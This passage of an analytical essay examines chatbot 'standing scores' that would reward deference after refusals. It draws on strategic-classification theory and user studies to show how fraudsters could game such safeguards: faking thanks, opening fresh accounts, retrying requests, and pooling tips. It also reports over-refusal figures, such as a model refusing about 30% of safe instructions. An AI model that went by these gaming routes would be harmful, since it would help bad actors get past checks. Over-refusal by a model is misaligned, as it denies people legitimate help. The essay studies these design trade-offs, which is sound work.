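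The researchers also propose resetting the history score periodically, which would erase the credit users had saved up. A reset would also erase the standing honest users had earned, along with any penalties the system didn't store separately.

The other safeguard is to verify users again after every ten high-risk interactions, whatever their score. This would catch expired credentials and could make stolen ones harder to use. It would not catch a real pharmacist who sells drugs illegally, because the pharmacist's license would pass each time. Ten dangerous interactions could also happen before the first check. It is unclear what the system would verify for someone who gained access through polite behavior rather than credentials.

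For topics where misuse could be catastrophic, Hu and colleagues suggest requiring a human expert's approval in addition to a high score. This is a stronger answer than re-verification because good behavior alone would never be enough. But it gives up much of the convenience of an automatic score, and it could delay the people with urgent professional needs whom the guardrail was designed to help.

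### When the system misses the harm

All these penalties require the system to detect that a message is harmful. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies what happens to a score when detection often fails. In its main example, a seller of refurbished phones knows which ones are defective and can admit it or lie. Admitting a defect raises the seller's public score. A lie lowers the score if it is discovered and leaves it unchanged if it isn't.

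Such a score overstates the seller's honesty. If *h* is the share of defective phones that the seller describes honestly and *p* is the chance that a lie comes to light, their updating rule makes the score settle around

h / (h + p(1 − h))

A seller who lies about half of the defective phones and gets caught one time in five would therefore score about 83%. A chatbot that misses most misuse would similarly overrate the people who misuse it. It might overrate them by more, since a seller has to give up a sale to gain credit and a user only has to send a harmless message.

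Arcaklioglu and Eksin also tested the idea that a dishonest seller should alternate between building up a score and exploiting it. When the score adjusts slowly, they find that no strategy earns more than holding one level of credibility with a steady mixture of honesty and lies. This makes a fraudster who sends 20 thank-yous for each harmful request a more natural worry than one who is polite for a year and then sends many harmful requests in a row.

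Their simulations show that cycles become profitable when demand is seasonal, because credibility is worth more at some times than at others. Its value would also vary for a fraudster waiting for tax season or someone planning a single attack. So the steady strategy seems more likely for routine fraud, and Sobel's patient strategy for rare, high-stakes harm. An operator who looked only for sudden changes in behavior would miss the routine fraud.

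The profit from managing the score disappears if buyers know how often lies go undetected and correct for it. The seller then does best by always being honest or always lying. An operator could in principle make the same correction by lowering every score to account for the misuse it probably missed, but that amount is hard to estimate.

### Making standing recover slowly

The worked score shows why slow recovery needs the waiting periods that Ellis proposes. Recovery takes 23 messages in that example, which is slow only if the user writes slowly. If the system counted at most one safe message a day, the same recovery would take more than three weeks, and a script would be no faster than a person.

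This would probably help most with impulsive users. Someone who loses standing during a late-night crisis could not talk the system into restoring it that night, and the crisis might have passed by the time their standing recovered. It would also stop a careless fraudster from apologizing and trying again the same evening.

A three-week wait for an account to recover would do less against people who plan ahead. By the reasoning Spence applied to job applicants, waiting separates users only if it is harder for ill-meaning ones. A patient fraudster may find it easier than a nurse who needs an answer this week and whose question the filter wrongly marked as unsafe. The fraudster can also leave 50 accounts to recover in the same three weeks.

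A system could make standing slow to gain as well as slow to regain. This would delay users who build up trust in order to exploit it, but every honest newcomer would face the same delay. Even a system that penalizes only bad behavior may need a similar delay if users can escape penalties by opening new accounts.

### When a new account costs nothing

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder in an online support group. After the members found her out, she turned up in other groups with new stories. They point out that people on the internet can shed a bad reputation by changing their name.

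In the simplified history score, a user whose first message is unsafe drops from 0.5 to 0.14 and needs 23 safe messages to reach 0.8. If the same user opens a new account, they start again at 0.5 and need only three. A score below 0.5 therefore penalizes only users who don't know this or who need to keep their account. Negative standing under Ellis's rule would have the same weakness.

Friedman and Resnick model the problem as a game in which randomly matched strangers either cooperate or cheat. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, while the partner loses 1. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment.

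Cooperation can survive in a large group if newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them, because this makes starting again as a newcomer unattractive. If all players instead responded to any cheating by refusing to cooperate, a single malicious player or an accidental keystroke would ruin the game for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can do significantly better than the one in which newcomers accept being cheated.

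The loss in average payoff depends on turnover. If a share α of the players is replaced each round, the average payoff is lower than under full cooperation by α/(2 − α), which is about 5% when a tenth of the players are replaced and 11% when a fifth are. A chatbot that many people use only once or twice would have very high turnover, so a large share of its users would be paying dues at any given time.

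For a chatbot, dues would mean refusing newcomers more often or, as Ellis proposes, asking them for more context. These dues are more wasteful than the ones in the game. An established player who cheats a newcomer gains some of what the newcomer loses, but nobody gains when a chatbot refuses a new user who has a good reason for asking. Friedman and Resnick note that schemes that start newcomers on low-stakes dealings are less efficient for this reason. The dues would also apply to people in distress who are using a chatbot for the first time.

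An entry fee could replace the dues, but it could also exclude poor people. In Friedman and Resnick's example, poor players feel the loss of each dollar 100 times as much as rich ones do, so a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating and starting again would keep the poor out altogether. A fraudster who expects to make thousands of dollars can easily pay for another account at a price that might prevent a student from opening a first one.

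Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a pseudonym that each person can get only once in each online community. A trusted organization checks who the person is and certifies the pseudonym with a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so that the signature comes through onto a letter the signer never reads. Neither the organization nor the community can then tell which pseudonym belongs to which person.

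With certified names like these, low standing could again work as a punishment, and newcomers would not need to be penalized for what other people might have done under old names. A well-behaved user could still be waiting for a request worth losing that trust over. But if the system detected this, the user could not start again under another certified name.

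## Theory: scoring behavior that people can fake

A designer who expects people to fake good behavior can account for this in the rules of a standing score. Computer scientists call the problem *strategic classification*. A system uses information about people to determine who gets something, and people who know its rules change that information.

### The system sets a rule and users respond

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that students do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school selected students by how many books their parents own, parents could buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

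"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant reads it and can then change what Jury sees. This takes effort or money, so Contestant does it only if acceptance is worth more. Jury tries to judge people as they were before they changed anything. Because it moves first and sticks to its rule, it can work out how people would respond to each possible rule and pick the one that leads to the fewest mistakes.

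How close Jury can get to perfect accuracy depends on the cost of each change. When every state has its own price, as a shelf of 100 books does, Hardt and colleagues' algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible result. For costs in general, even a roughly optimal rule can be too hard for any known efficient algorithm to find.

They tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that a spammer loses a lot by removing a link to malware, because the message no longer serves its purpose without it. Their algorithm beat a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed losses were partly wrong.

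A chatbot could look for something similar in the request itself. For example, it could offer to write a scene in which two characters discuss a phishing email without quoting it. A novelist may lose little by accepting, but a fraudster needs the text of the email.

### Raising the bar

Suppose a system scores users from 1 to 10 and gives access to sensitive answers at 6 points. There are 100 users, ten at each score. If nobody fakes anything, the scores are accurate, so the 50 users with at least 6 points deserve access and the other 50 do not. But users can fake extra points with displays of deference, and each faked point costs a quarter of what access is worth to them. Four points cost exactly as much as access is worth, so anyone up to four points short will fake the difference. (Hardt and colleagues assume that people who would only break even don't bother. The example assumes that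 they do.)

With the bar at 6, users who score 2, 3, 4 or 5 all fake enough points to get in. The system can stop them by raising the bar to 10. A user with 5 points would then have to fake five more, which takes more effort than access is worth, while a user with 6 needs only four, which is just worth the effort. All 50 deserving users get in and nobody else does. But those who score 6 to 9 now have to fake points too, and for a user with 6, the effort cancels out the entire benefit of access.

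| Bar | Undeserving users who get in | Correct decisions | Average cost to deserving users, as a share of what access is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 60% | 0% |
| 7 | 30 | 70% | 5% |
| 8 | 20 | 80% | 15% |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 30% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column the *social burden*, meaning the average cost to deserving people of being accepted. They prove that, in a wide range of settings, whenever a system becomes more accurate by raising its bar above the level that would be right without gaming, the burden on deserving people rises too. In the example, the burden rises faster and faster, with the first ten-point gain in accuracy adding 5 percentage points and the last adding 20.

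Milli and colleagues argue that the best bar will often be somewhere in between. An agency handing out disaster relief, for example, shouldn't make desperate people work hard to prove they need help, but it also shouldn't give much of its aid to people who don't need it.

The example favors the designer by assuming that faking a point takes effort worth a quarter of the value of access. If the effort were worth a ninth or less, even a user with 1 point could reach 10, and no bar on the scale would keep anyone out. Typing "thank you" surely takes less effort than that, so requiring thanks would place a small burden on deserving users without keeping anyone out.

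### When performing costs some people more

So far we have assumed that faking a point is equally hard for everyone. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies what happens when faking is harder for one group than another and the system has to use the same rule for both.

Suppose that for a second group of users, the effort of faking one point is half of what access is worth, so they will fake at most two. A bar of 10 is right for the first group but shuts out deserving members of the second who score 6 or 7. Lowering the bar to 8 fixes this but lets in undeserving members of the first group who score 4 or 5. A bar of 9 makes some mistakes of both kinds. Any bar from 8 to 10 therefore errs only in favor of the group that can fake more easily or against the other group. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan prove that this is true of every rule a sensible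 designer would choose.

People who write in a second language could easily be in the group that finds it harder to raise its score, since a gracious reply or a persuasive reflection takes them more work. They may also start with a lower score. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who treats grammatical errors in job applications as a sign of carelessness, and so underrates careful applicants who are not native speakers. A chatbot might similarly mistake a non-native speaker's blunt phrasing for irritation.

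Some neurodivergent users might have the same two disadvantages. An autistic user may see no point in thanking a computer program, or may have to work out which phrases sound gracious. A user with ADHD may find it harder than others to sit through a ten-minute breathing exercise. This is an inference from the models, which don't estimate how large such effects would be in practice.

Milli and colleagues prove that either disadvantage makes the burden on the two groups more unequal as the bar rises. They illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a lender who raises the bar to guard against gaming increases the burden on Black borrowers more.

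The people who can easily fake deference may also include those the system most needs to stop. In Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan's model, the effort of faking is measured relative to how much a person values acceptance, so the same effort is a smaller burden for a fraudster with a lot to gain than for a student who is merely curious. The system would then tend to accept the fraudster and refuse the student.

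Helping the disadvantaged group to perform can backfire. Suppose the system sets the bar at 8, then gives the second group a tool that suggests gracious replies, which makes faking as easy for them as for the first group. The system can now raise the bar to 10 and judge both groups perfectly. But the average effort deserving users put in rises from 30% to 50% of the value of access in the second group, and from 15% to 50% in the first. No user in either group is better off. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan show that subsidies can have this effect, although they don't always.

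### Giving fakeable behavior less weight

Instead of demanding more of a behavior that people can fake, a designer can let it count for less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. In their model,

observed behavior = natural behavior + *m* × weight × gaming ability

The designer wants to know a person's natural behavior but sees only the total. The weight is how strongly the decision depends on what the designer sees, and *m* is how easy the behavior is to fake. As in their earlier model, some people are better at faking than others, so the designer can't subtract the same amount from everyone.

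In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, a designer who forgot about gaming would use a weight of 1. People would respond by faking, which makes the data less reliable, and a designer who kept re-estimating the weight from new data would settle at about 0.68. The best weight is even lower, about 0.59. By their formula, the average squared error is 1 if the designer ignores the behavior, 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59. The improvement from 0.32 to 0.29 is small, but they show that it can be much larger when people whose natural behavior is worse are also better at gaming, as fraudsters may well be.

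The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once people know that the behavior counts for less, they fake it less, and the new data would justify a weight of about 0.74. An operator who retrained a chatbot on recent conversations might notice that thanks had become a better guide to intentions and reward them more. Users would then have more reason to fake thanks, and the improvement would disappear.

The best weight for something as easy to fake as thanks is close to zero. If faking were ten times as easy in Frankel and Kartik's example, their formula would put the best weight at about 0.16, and the weight would keep falling toward zero as faking got easier. Milli and colleagues similarly argue that the number of likes on a social network page may help predict how good the page is, but is so easy to inflate that a robust ranking would give it little weight.

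### Gaming and improvement

These models treat everything people do to raise their scores as fakery, but some of it might benefit them. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes *gaming*, which changes the system's prediction but not the outcome it is meant to predict, from *improvement*, which changes both.

Miller and colleagues give the example of a company that prefers to hire programmers who have contributed to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who do it to impress the company will also improve. If good programmers happen to contribute more, the same applicants will look better without improving. The company's records might show the same correlation between contributing and skill in either case. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at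 least as hard as working out what causes what.

By this test, thanking a chatbot or writing "fair enough" is gaming, because a fraudster who does it is no less likely to commit fraud. Dropping an impulsive request or using a resource could count as improvement, since either might make a distressed person safer.

A breathing exercise won't change a fraudster's plans, so any credit for it should count only toward topics such as self-harm. Ellis's proposal uses an overall average, which would also apply some of that credit to fraud and weapons.

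The chatbot also has to reward something it can observe, such as a click on a link, even though clicking doesn't make anyone safer. Miller and colleagues show that rewarding a measure like this can still lead people to improve if improving is the easiest way to raise their score. This is unlikely for clicks, because opening a page is easier than reading it. Asking users what they found difficult about an exercise might work better, since trying the exercise could be the easiest way to give a convincing answer. But a user could also get another chatbot to write the answer.

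A stricter rule can lead some people to improve rather than fake. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who choose between faking, improving and doing nothing. Improving is harder than faking but tends to raise scores more. When the passing score is high, faking is less likely to be enough, so some unqualified people improve instead.

This somewhat supports asking a user in crisis for more than a click. But Alhanouti and Naghizadeh assume that anyone who chooses to improve succeeds, and it is unclear whether treatment helps people who accept it under pressure. The argument also doesn't apply to a novelist who asks for a phishing email. The novelist has no bad intentions to improve, so a stricter rule leaves them to either perform deference or give up.

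Operators might hope to learn by trial and error which behaviors matter. In *Gaming Helps!*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) imagine a university that favors applicants whose parents drive an expensive car to the visit day. Families start renting expensive cars, the cars stop predicting who will do well, and the university's next formula gives them less weight. If the university favors high school grades instead, students study harder and do better at university, so grades keep their weight.

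Retraining can correct a university's scoring rule only if the university finds out how its students do. Students must also respond to the rule with real changes such as studying, because cheating on an exam would not show whether knowledge matters. A chatbot's operator seldom learns the outcome, so retraining might never correct a rule that rewards users for saying thanks.

### Keeping the rule secret

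One of Ellis's safeguards is to hide some of the rules. In the worked example, if nobody knew how to earn points, nobody would fake them, and a bar of 6 would sort all 100 users correctly without burdening anyone. If the undeserving users learned how to earn points, 40 of them would get in, just as they would under an open rule.

Secrecy does more damage if the designer has already raised the bar to allow for gaming. Suppose the bar is 10 and nobody knows how to earn points. Only the ten users who naturally score 10 get in, and the system refuses 40 deserving users who would have performed if they had known to. To set a hidden bar correctly, the designer has to guess how much users know.

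*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the error under a hidden rule minus the error under an open one. The paper identifies conditions under which this difference is positive, meaning that the system makes fewer errors if it publishes its rule.

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reach a similar conclusion about rules that change over time. In their model, users don't know the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones. In the worst case, this multiplies the system's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long users remember old rules, so a γ of 0.9 means ten times as many mistakes. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same. That number would be very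 large for a display that anyone can copy.

This is partly because people who can see that they won't pass usually don't change their behavior, so the system observes how they normally act. People who are guessing may change their behavior even when it doesn't help, and the system then has to learn from the altered behavior. Shao and colleagues' results are worst-case limits, not descriptions of a typical case. They also apply only to systems that don't use randomness and that find out after each decision whether it was right. Chatbots seldom get that feedback.

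Secret scoring rules also tend to get out. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, measured how quickly this could happen, using simulated users and real credit card fraud records. While users acted alone, hiding a fixed rule worked at least as well as the best open alternative they tried. Once users began to share their outcomes, the advantage disappeared within 100 reports, even though about one report in 20 was false. The early advantage was larger on two other datasets, but they conclude that it lasts only until users have pooled enough information.

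A chatbot's rule could be harder to work out than the simple decision trees in this experiment, but users don't need to know the whole rule to benefit from it. Thanking the chatbot when it refuses is an obvious thing to try, and users of a busy forum could test it in an afternoon.

A designer could also reveal only part of the scoring rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) suggest publishing several possible rules and secretly using one of them. They compare this to an employer who announces that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at only one have to prepare for both, and some will decide it isn't worth the effort. In a small test on artificial data, accuracy rose from 88.4% with a single published rule to 94.5% with two possible rules and 99.2% with three.

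More ambiguity did not always help, because under a fixed rule, adding possibilities can only make it harder for deserving people to be sure of passing. The approach also assumes that people won't make an effort unless they are certain it will be worthwhile. This may describe a job applicant with one interview, but a fraudster who can try a different tactic every few minutes has little reason to be so cautious.

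### Leaving part of the decision to chance

A random rule, unlike a secret one, can still work when everybody knows about it. In the worked example, suppose users with up to 3 points never get access, and each further point raises their chance by 20 percentage points, up to 100% at 8 points. Faking a point uses up 25% of what access is worth and raises the chance of getting it by at most 20 percentage points, so nobody fakes. On average, the system lets in six undeserving users and refuses six deserving ones, so it is right 88% of the time. A fixed bar of 9 is right 90% of the time, but only because deserving users perform, which uses up 30% of what access is worth.

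Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, define the efficiency of such rules as accuracy minus the effort that gaming forces on qualified people. They prove that for a single score, under fairly general assumptions about how much effort faking takes, the most efficient random rule gives nobody a reason to fake.

Geary and Gouk propose publishing two different rules and choosing between them at random for each decision. Someone able to satisfy either rule may be unable to satisfy both, and a 50% chance may not be worth the effort of satisfying one. On three datasets, this raised accuracy by as much as 8 to 15 percentage points over the best single rule. But it helped only when faking was moderately difficult. When everyone was able to fake, neither the random choice nor a single rule did better than a coin toss.

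Saying thank you takes so little effort that it falls into that last case. If the effort offsets 1% of an answer's value to the user, everyone will say thank you unless doing so raises the chance of getting the answer by less than one percentage point. With an effect that small, the system might as well ignore thanks, and Frankel and Kartik's argument leads to the same conclusion.

Chatbots have another weakness, because users can ask again. If each attempt is a new draw, a user with a 20% chance of getting an answer has about a 67% chance of getting one within five attempts. The system could keep the result of the first draw, but it would then need to recognize the same request in different words and the same person on a different account.

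The operator may also be tempted to abandon a random rule. Once nobody fakes, the operator can see everyone's true score and would make fewer mistakes by switching to a fixed bar of 6. Users would eventually notice and start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a random rule is more accurate than every fixed one. Geary and Gouk suggest that outsiders may need to audit the draws, or the operator may need a source of randomness anyone can check.

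### What hidden rules cost users

A nurse who asks about an overdose and is refused under a hidden rule can't tell whether the cause was the question, a curt reply last week or an unlucky draw. If the system has made a mistake, the nurse can't point it out, and can say little in an appeal beyond claiming to be honest, which a fraudster would also claim. The human staff in Ellis's proposal could look up the reason, but they couldn't explain it without revealing the rule.

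Hidden rules also favor people with the right contacts. Regular users of a forum where people trade tips will soon learn what the system rewards, but someone using a chatbot for the first time in a crisis won't. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) models two groups that each see only part of a scoring rule. Each group works on what it knows about and may neglect other things that count. Milli and colleagues treat poor access to information as another reason performing is harder for some groups. They point to high-achieving students from low-income families, who often don't apply to selective colleges that would be cheaper after financial aid.

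Random rules are unfair in a different way, because two nurses with the same record can ask the same question and get different answers. Braverman and Garg note that the law may forbid this in some settings. Geary and Gouk reply that fixed rules are unfair too, since a bar high enough to deter gaming turns away deserving people who lack the means to perform. A published random rule at least lets people know their chances. But someone who loses the draw has nothing to contest, even if they urgently need the answer.

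Hardt and colleagues observe that regulation sometimes requires transparency where the public interest is at stake. An operator can meet such a requirement more easily if its rule depends on things that are hard to fake. Announcing that thanks do not affect a user's score would not help fraudsters, and it would let users object to a refusal they found unreasonable without worrying about their tone.

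## Experiments on how users react to refusals and how models react to users

The example of 1,000 refused users assumed that well-meaning users naturally give thanks more often than harmful ones. Experiments can test that assumption, and also whether chatbots already respond to courtesy, or to what users say about themselves, when users have no standing score.

### One request, two motives

Zheng and colleagues wrote neutral-sounding requests and gave each one a harmless and a harmful motive. For example, a participant who asked which documents are needed to verify someone's identity might be playing a notary preparing for a signing or someone planning to steal an identity.

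Each of the 480 participants made eight requests, four with each kind of motive, for a total of 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance, in five styles. A flat refusal gives no reason, an explained refusal gives one, and a redirection offers something related instead. Partial compliance provides general information without usable details and never mentions refusing. The fifth style is a full answer. For some participants, the chatbots refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, and for the rest they did the reverse. Participants rated each response on several seven-point scales right after reading it.

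Response style made a large difference. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. Motive explained 2.3% of the variation in how helpful participants found the response, and at most 0.1% of the variation in the other six ratings, including frustration and satisfaction.

Those percentages may understate the role of motive, because the calculation also takes into account how far participants thought the chatbot should have complied, which depends partly on the motive they were playing. The averages below avoid this problem. They are sums of terms from Zheng and colleagues' other published regressions and assume that the groups were of equal size.

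| Response | Frustration with a harmless motive (1–7) | Frustration with a harmful motive (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Explained refusal | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Redirection | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Partial compliance | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Full answer | 2.1 | 2.5 |

After a flat refusal, participants with a harmless motive were about half a point more frustrated than those with a harmful one. Zheng and colleagues write the opposite, that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They base this on a regression with separate terms for the motive, the response, and whether the chatbot had treated the right request as harmful. In their design, the first two determine the third, so the regression cannot separate their effects, and only the combined effects have a clear meaning.

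If people who are more frustrated are less likely to say thank you, a reward for thanks would slightly favor the identity thief over the notary. But the gap in frustration is small, and it may have another cause. The participants whose harmless requests were refused had also seen the same chatbots help with harmful ones, which could have made the refusals more annoying.

The style of the refusal matters more for a standing score. Suppose 60% of users give thanks after a gentle refusal and 20% after a flat one, whatever their motives. An operator that rewrote its flat refusals as gentle ones would receive three times as many thanks for them, and its users' standing would rise although none had become safer. Users who mostly asked about topics that get flat refusals would also have fewer chances to earn standing than equally honest users who asked about other topics.

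### What people feel and what they type

The participants had no standing to gain, so the study can only show how people react without a reward. They also rated the responses without replying to them, and a very frustrated person may still type "thanks anyway". *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports a similar gap between ratings and behavior. When an AI adviser tailored its advice to a person's situation, the share of participants who reconsidered a decision rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

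The motives were imaginary too. Paid participants briefly imagined being, for example, an identity thief, without the money a real one has at stake, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that they stayed in their roles. Some of the harmful motives were also mild, such as wanting information on the benefits of a balanced diet for a misleading advertisement. The finding about style is more secure than the finding about motive, because participants actually read the refusals but only imagined the motives.

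Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users give two models the same prompt and pick the better response or call a tie. These users bring their own requests, so their motives are real, but researchers can only guess what they are. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no live data, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Longer ethical refusals did better than short ones, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that wording matters.

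Pasch also used an automatic filter to pick out prompts that looked harmful. The filter left 70% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals unflagged, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users seem to have minded ethical refusals less when their prompts were flagged as illicit, since these refusals won 15% of the time on those prompts and 7% on unflagged ones.

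Pasch's explanation is that people accept a refusal more readily when they can see the reason for it. Another possible explanation is that both models were more likely to refuse an illicit prompt, which left the user with no real answer to prefer. Just over half of the comparisons on illicit prompts ended in a tie, compared with 38% on unflagged prompts. On either explanation, a user's calm acceptance of a refusal would be poor evidence that the request was harmless.

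Reactions also depend on how many refusals someone has already had. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people responses to 18 questions. When two responses were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could have been due to chance. People who strongly dislike uncertainty gave lower ratings to systems that refused.

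These refusals cited missing or conflicting information, not safety. If safety refusals have a similar effect, a nurse whose work questions keep triggering a filter would soon stop being gracious, even when the chatbot explained itself well. A fraudster on a new account might be getting a first refusal and so find it easier to be polite.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including both users and mental health professionals, about chatbot refusals when people seek mental health support. The study covers what users expected beforehand, how the refusal was worded, any referral to other help, and what happened afterward. The user's reply to the refusal is only one moment in this experience, and its tone may not show whether they later seek help. For example, a user who snaps at the chatbot might still call the helpline an hour later.

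### Polite prompts and better answers

Researchers have tested the effect of courtesy on models mainly by asking exam questions in different tones. Older studies linked rude prompts to worse answers, but newer results conflict. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked GPT-4o 50 questions. The model got 80.8% right with very polite wording and 84.8% with very rude wording, a difference equivalent to only two questions.

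*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the reverse with models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families. Neutral or very polite prompts led to higher accuracy than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o again, with 570 questions and ten runs, and found almost no difference. Accuracy was 88.70% with polite prompts and 89.04% with rude ones.

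*No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) compared 22,500 prompts and responses in three languages and found that politeness improved quality by up to 11%, though not for every model or language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that the relationship between tone and quality is not stable across model generations.

This effect changes too much for a designer to rely on it. It is also the wrong effect for judging a standing score, because it concerns accuracy on history questions rather than willingness to answer risky ones.

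### Friendliness and good intentions inside a model

Research on how models represent their users is more relevant to the question. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models read conversations and answer multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their intent was good-faith or abusive. The researchers then looked for patterns in each model's internal activity that matched its answers.

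They found that four judgments about users corresponded to nearly the same direction of change in a model's activity: from ill-meaning to well-meaning, from hostile to conversational, from skeptical of AI to trusting it, and from tolerating few errors to tolerating many. The average similarity was 0.91, on a scale where 1 means an identical direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

In one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, a user's position on this line predicted with 88% accuracy, across 390 prompts, whether the model would refuse. That could partly reflect the requests, since a dangerous question makes the person asking it look dangerous. But in a separate test, Holmov and colleagues kept the request fixed and changed only the model's internal estimate of intent, which also changed how often it refused.

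So a model might treat a friendly, trusting manner as a sign of good intentions even without a rule to do so. If a designer then added a reward for thanks, the same politeness would count twice, in the model's judgment and in the score.

The data may partly explain the overlap. A little over half of the 58,000 conversations were adversarial prompts from a safety dataset, and the rest were ordinary chats. If most of the hostile users were also ill-meaning, the method would have had trouble distinguishing hostility from ill intent. Holmov and colleagues also did not test whether a thank-you moves a user along the line.

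Scripted conversations could test whether a user's reaction to a refusal affects how the model answers the next question. The scripted user would make a request, receive a refusal, and reply with thanks, a neutral remark or a complaint before asking a second question that is the same in every version. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studies a related behavior with a scripted user who turns down a referral to professional help up to ten times, to see when the chatbot stops offering one. The same method could show whether accepting the referral makes the chatbot more open later.

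### What users say about themselves

When Zheng and colleagues gave nine models a stated motive along with each request, the models often answered a request if the motive was harmless and refused the same request if the motive was harmful. The models could not check whether a stated motive was true.

Details about a user's identity have less predictable effects. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' accuracy and willingness to answer dangerous questions varied with who the user seemed to be. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no difference in access among users from eight identity groups who made harmless requests, such as for career advice, because the models never refused.

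A model can also make access harder without refusing. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that requests for clarification, which delayed the answer, were concentrated among users who had stated their identity. If the same pattern held under Ellis's proposal, where asking for context is the standard response to a new user with a sensitive question, some groups might have to explain themselves more often than others before they could earn any standing.

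Personal information about a user can make a model more cautious or more lenient, so an operator can't assume that more background will lead to more caution. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most models refused harmful tasks more often when they had a short biography of the user, whether or not the biography mentioned a mental health condition. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that stored memories and profiles could make assistants more lenient.

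### Two tests of personalized safety

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark that tests whether models adjust to the person asking. It has 157 profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 instructions that would be safe for most people but not for the user in the profile. In one example, a user convicted of arson asks for the best way to start a fire quickly. In another, a pregnant user tells a shopping agent to buy alcohol.

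The 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier, refused an average of 18.6% of these instructions. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of the instructions when they were safe for the user. Its score rose to 83.5% when the researchers had it work out what to avoid for that user before responding. Newer models may well do better, so the low average is best treated as an early baseline.

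The benchmark treats every profile as true. To create the safe versions, In and colleagues replaced the risky profile with a safer one, such as that of a healthy adult man with no criminal record. A model does well if it refuses the person with a conviction and helps the healthy man, but outside the benchmark the person with a conviction could type the healthy man's description. A system built this way would penalize users for being honest about their past. It could also refuse someone for an old conviction long after they had changed, which Ellis wanted to avoid in the case of past self-harm.

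Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PSG-Agent*, designed a guardrail that infers the user's profile instead of asking for it. One component reads the chat history and the current request to estimate things like the user's health, job, personality and emotional state. Another uses this profile to score the request's risk from 0 to 100, and chooses to allow the request, allow it with safeguards, refuse it and offer an alternative, or just refuse it. The system also keeps a ledger for each user and is more cautious if it contains recent violations. Unlike Hu, Dong and Huang, Wu and colleagues don't describe giving users credit for harmless messages.

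PSG-Agent decided correctly in 79.7% of about 2,900 test cases in which the right decision depended on the user, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o when it saw only the request. Also giving GPT-4o the chat history did not help, so a long record is not much use to a model that isn't set up to look for anything in it. PSG-Agent still caught only about 62% of the requests it should have refused.

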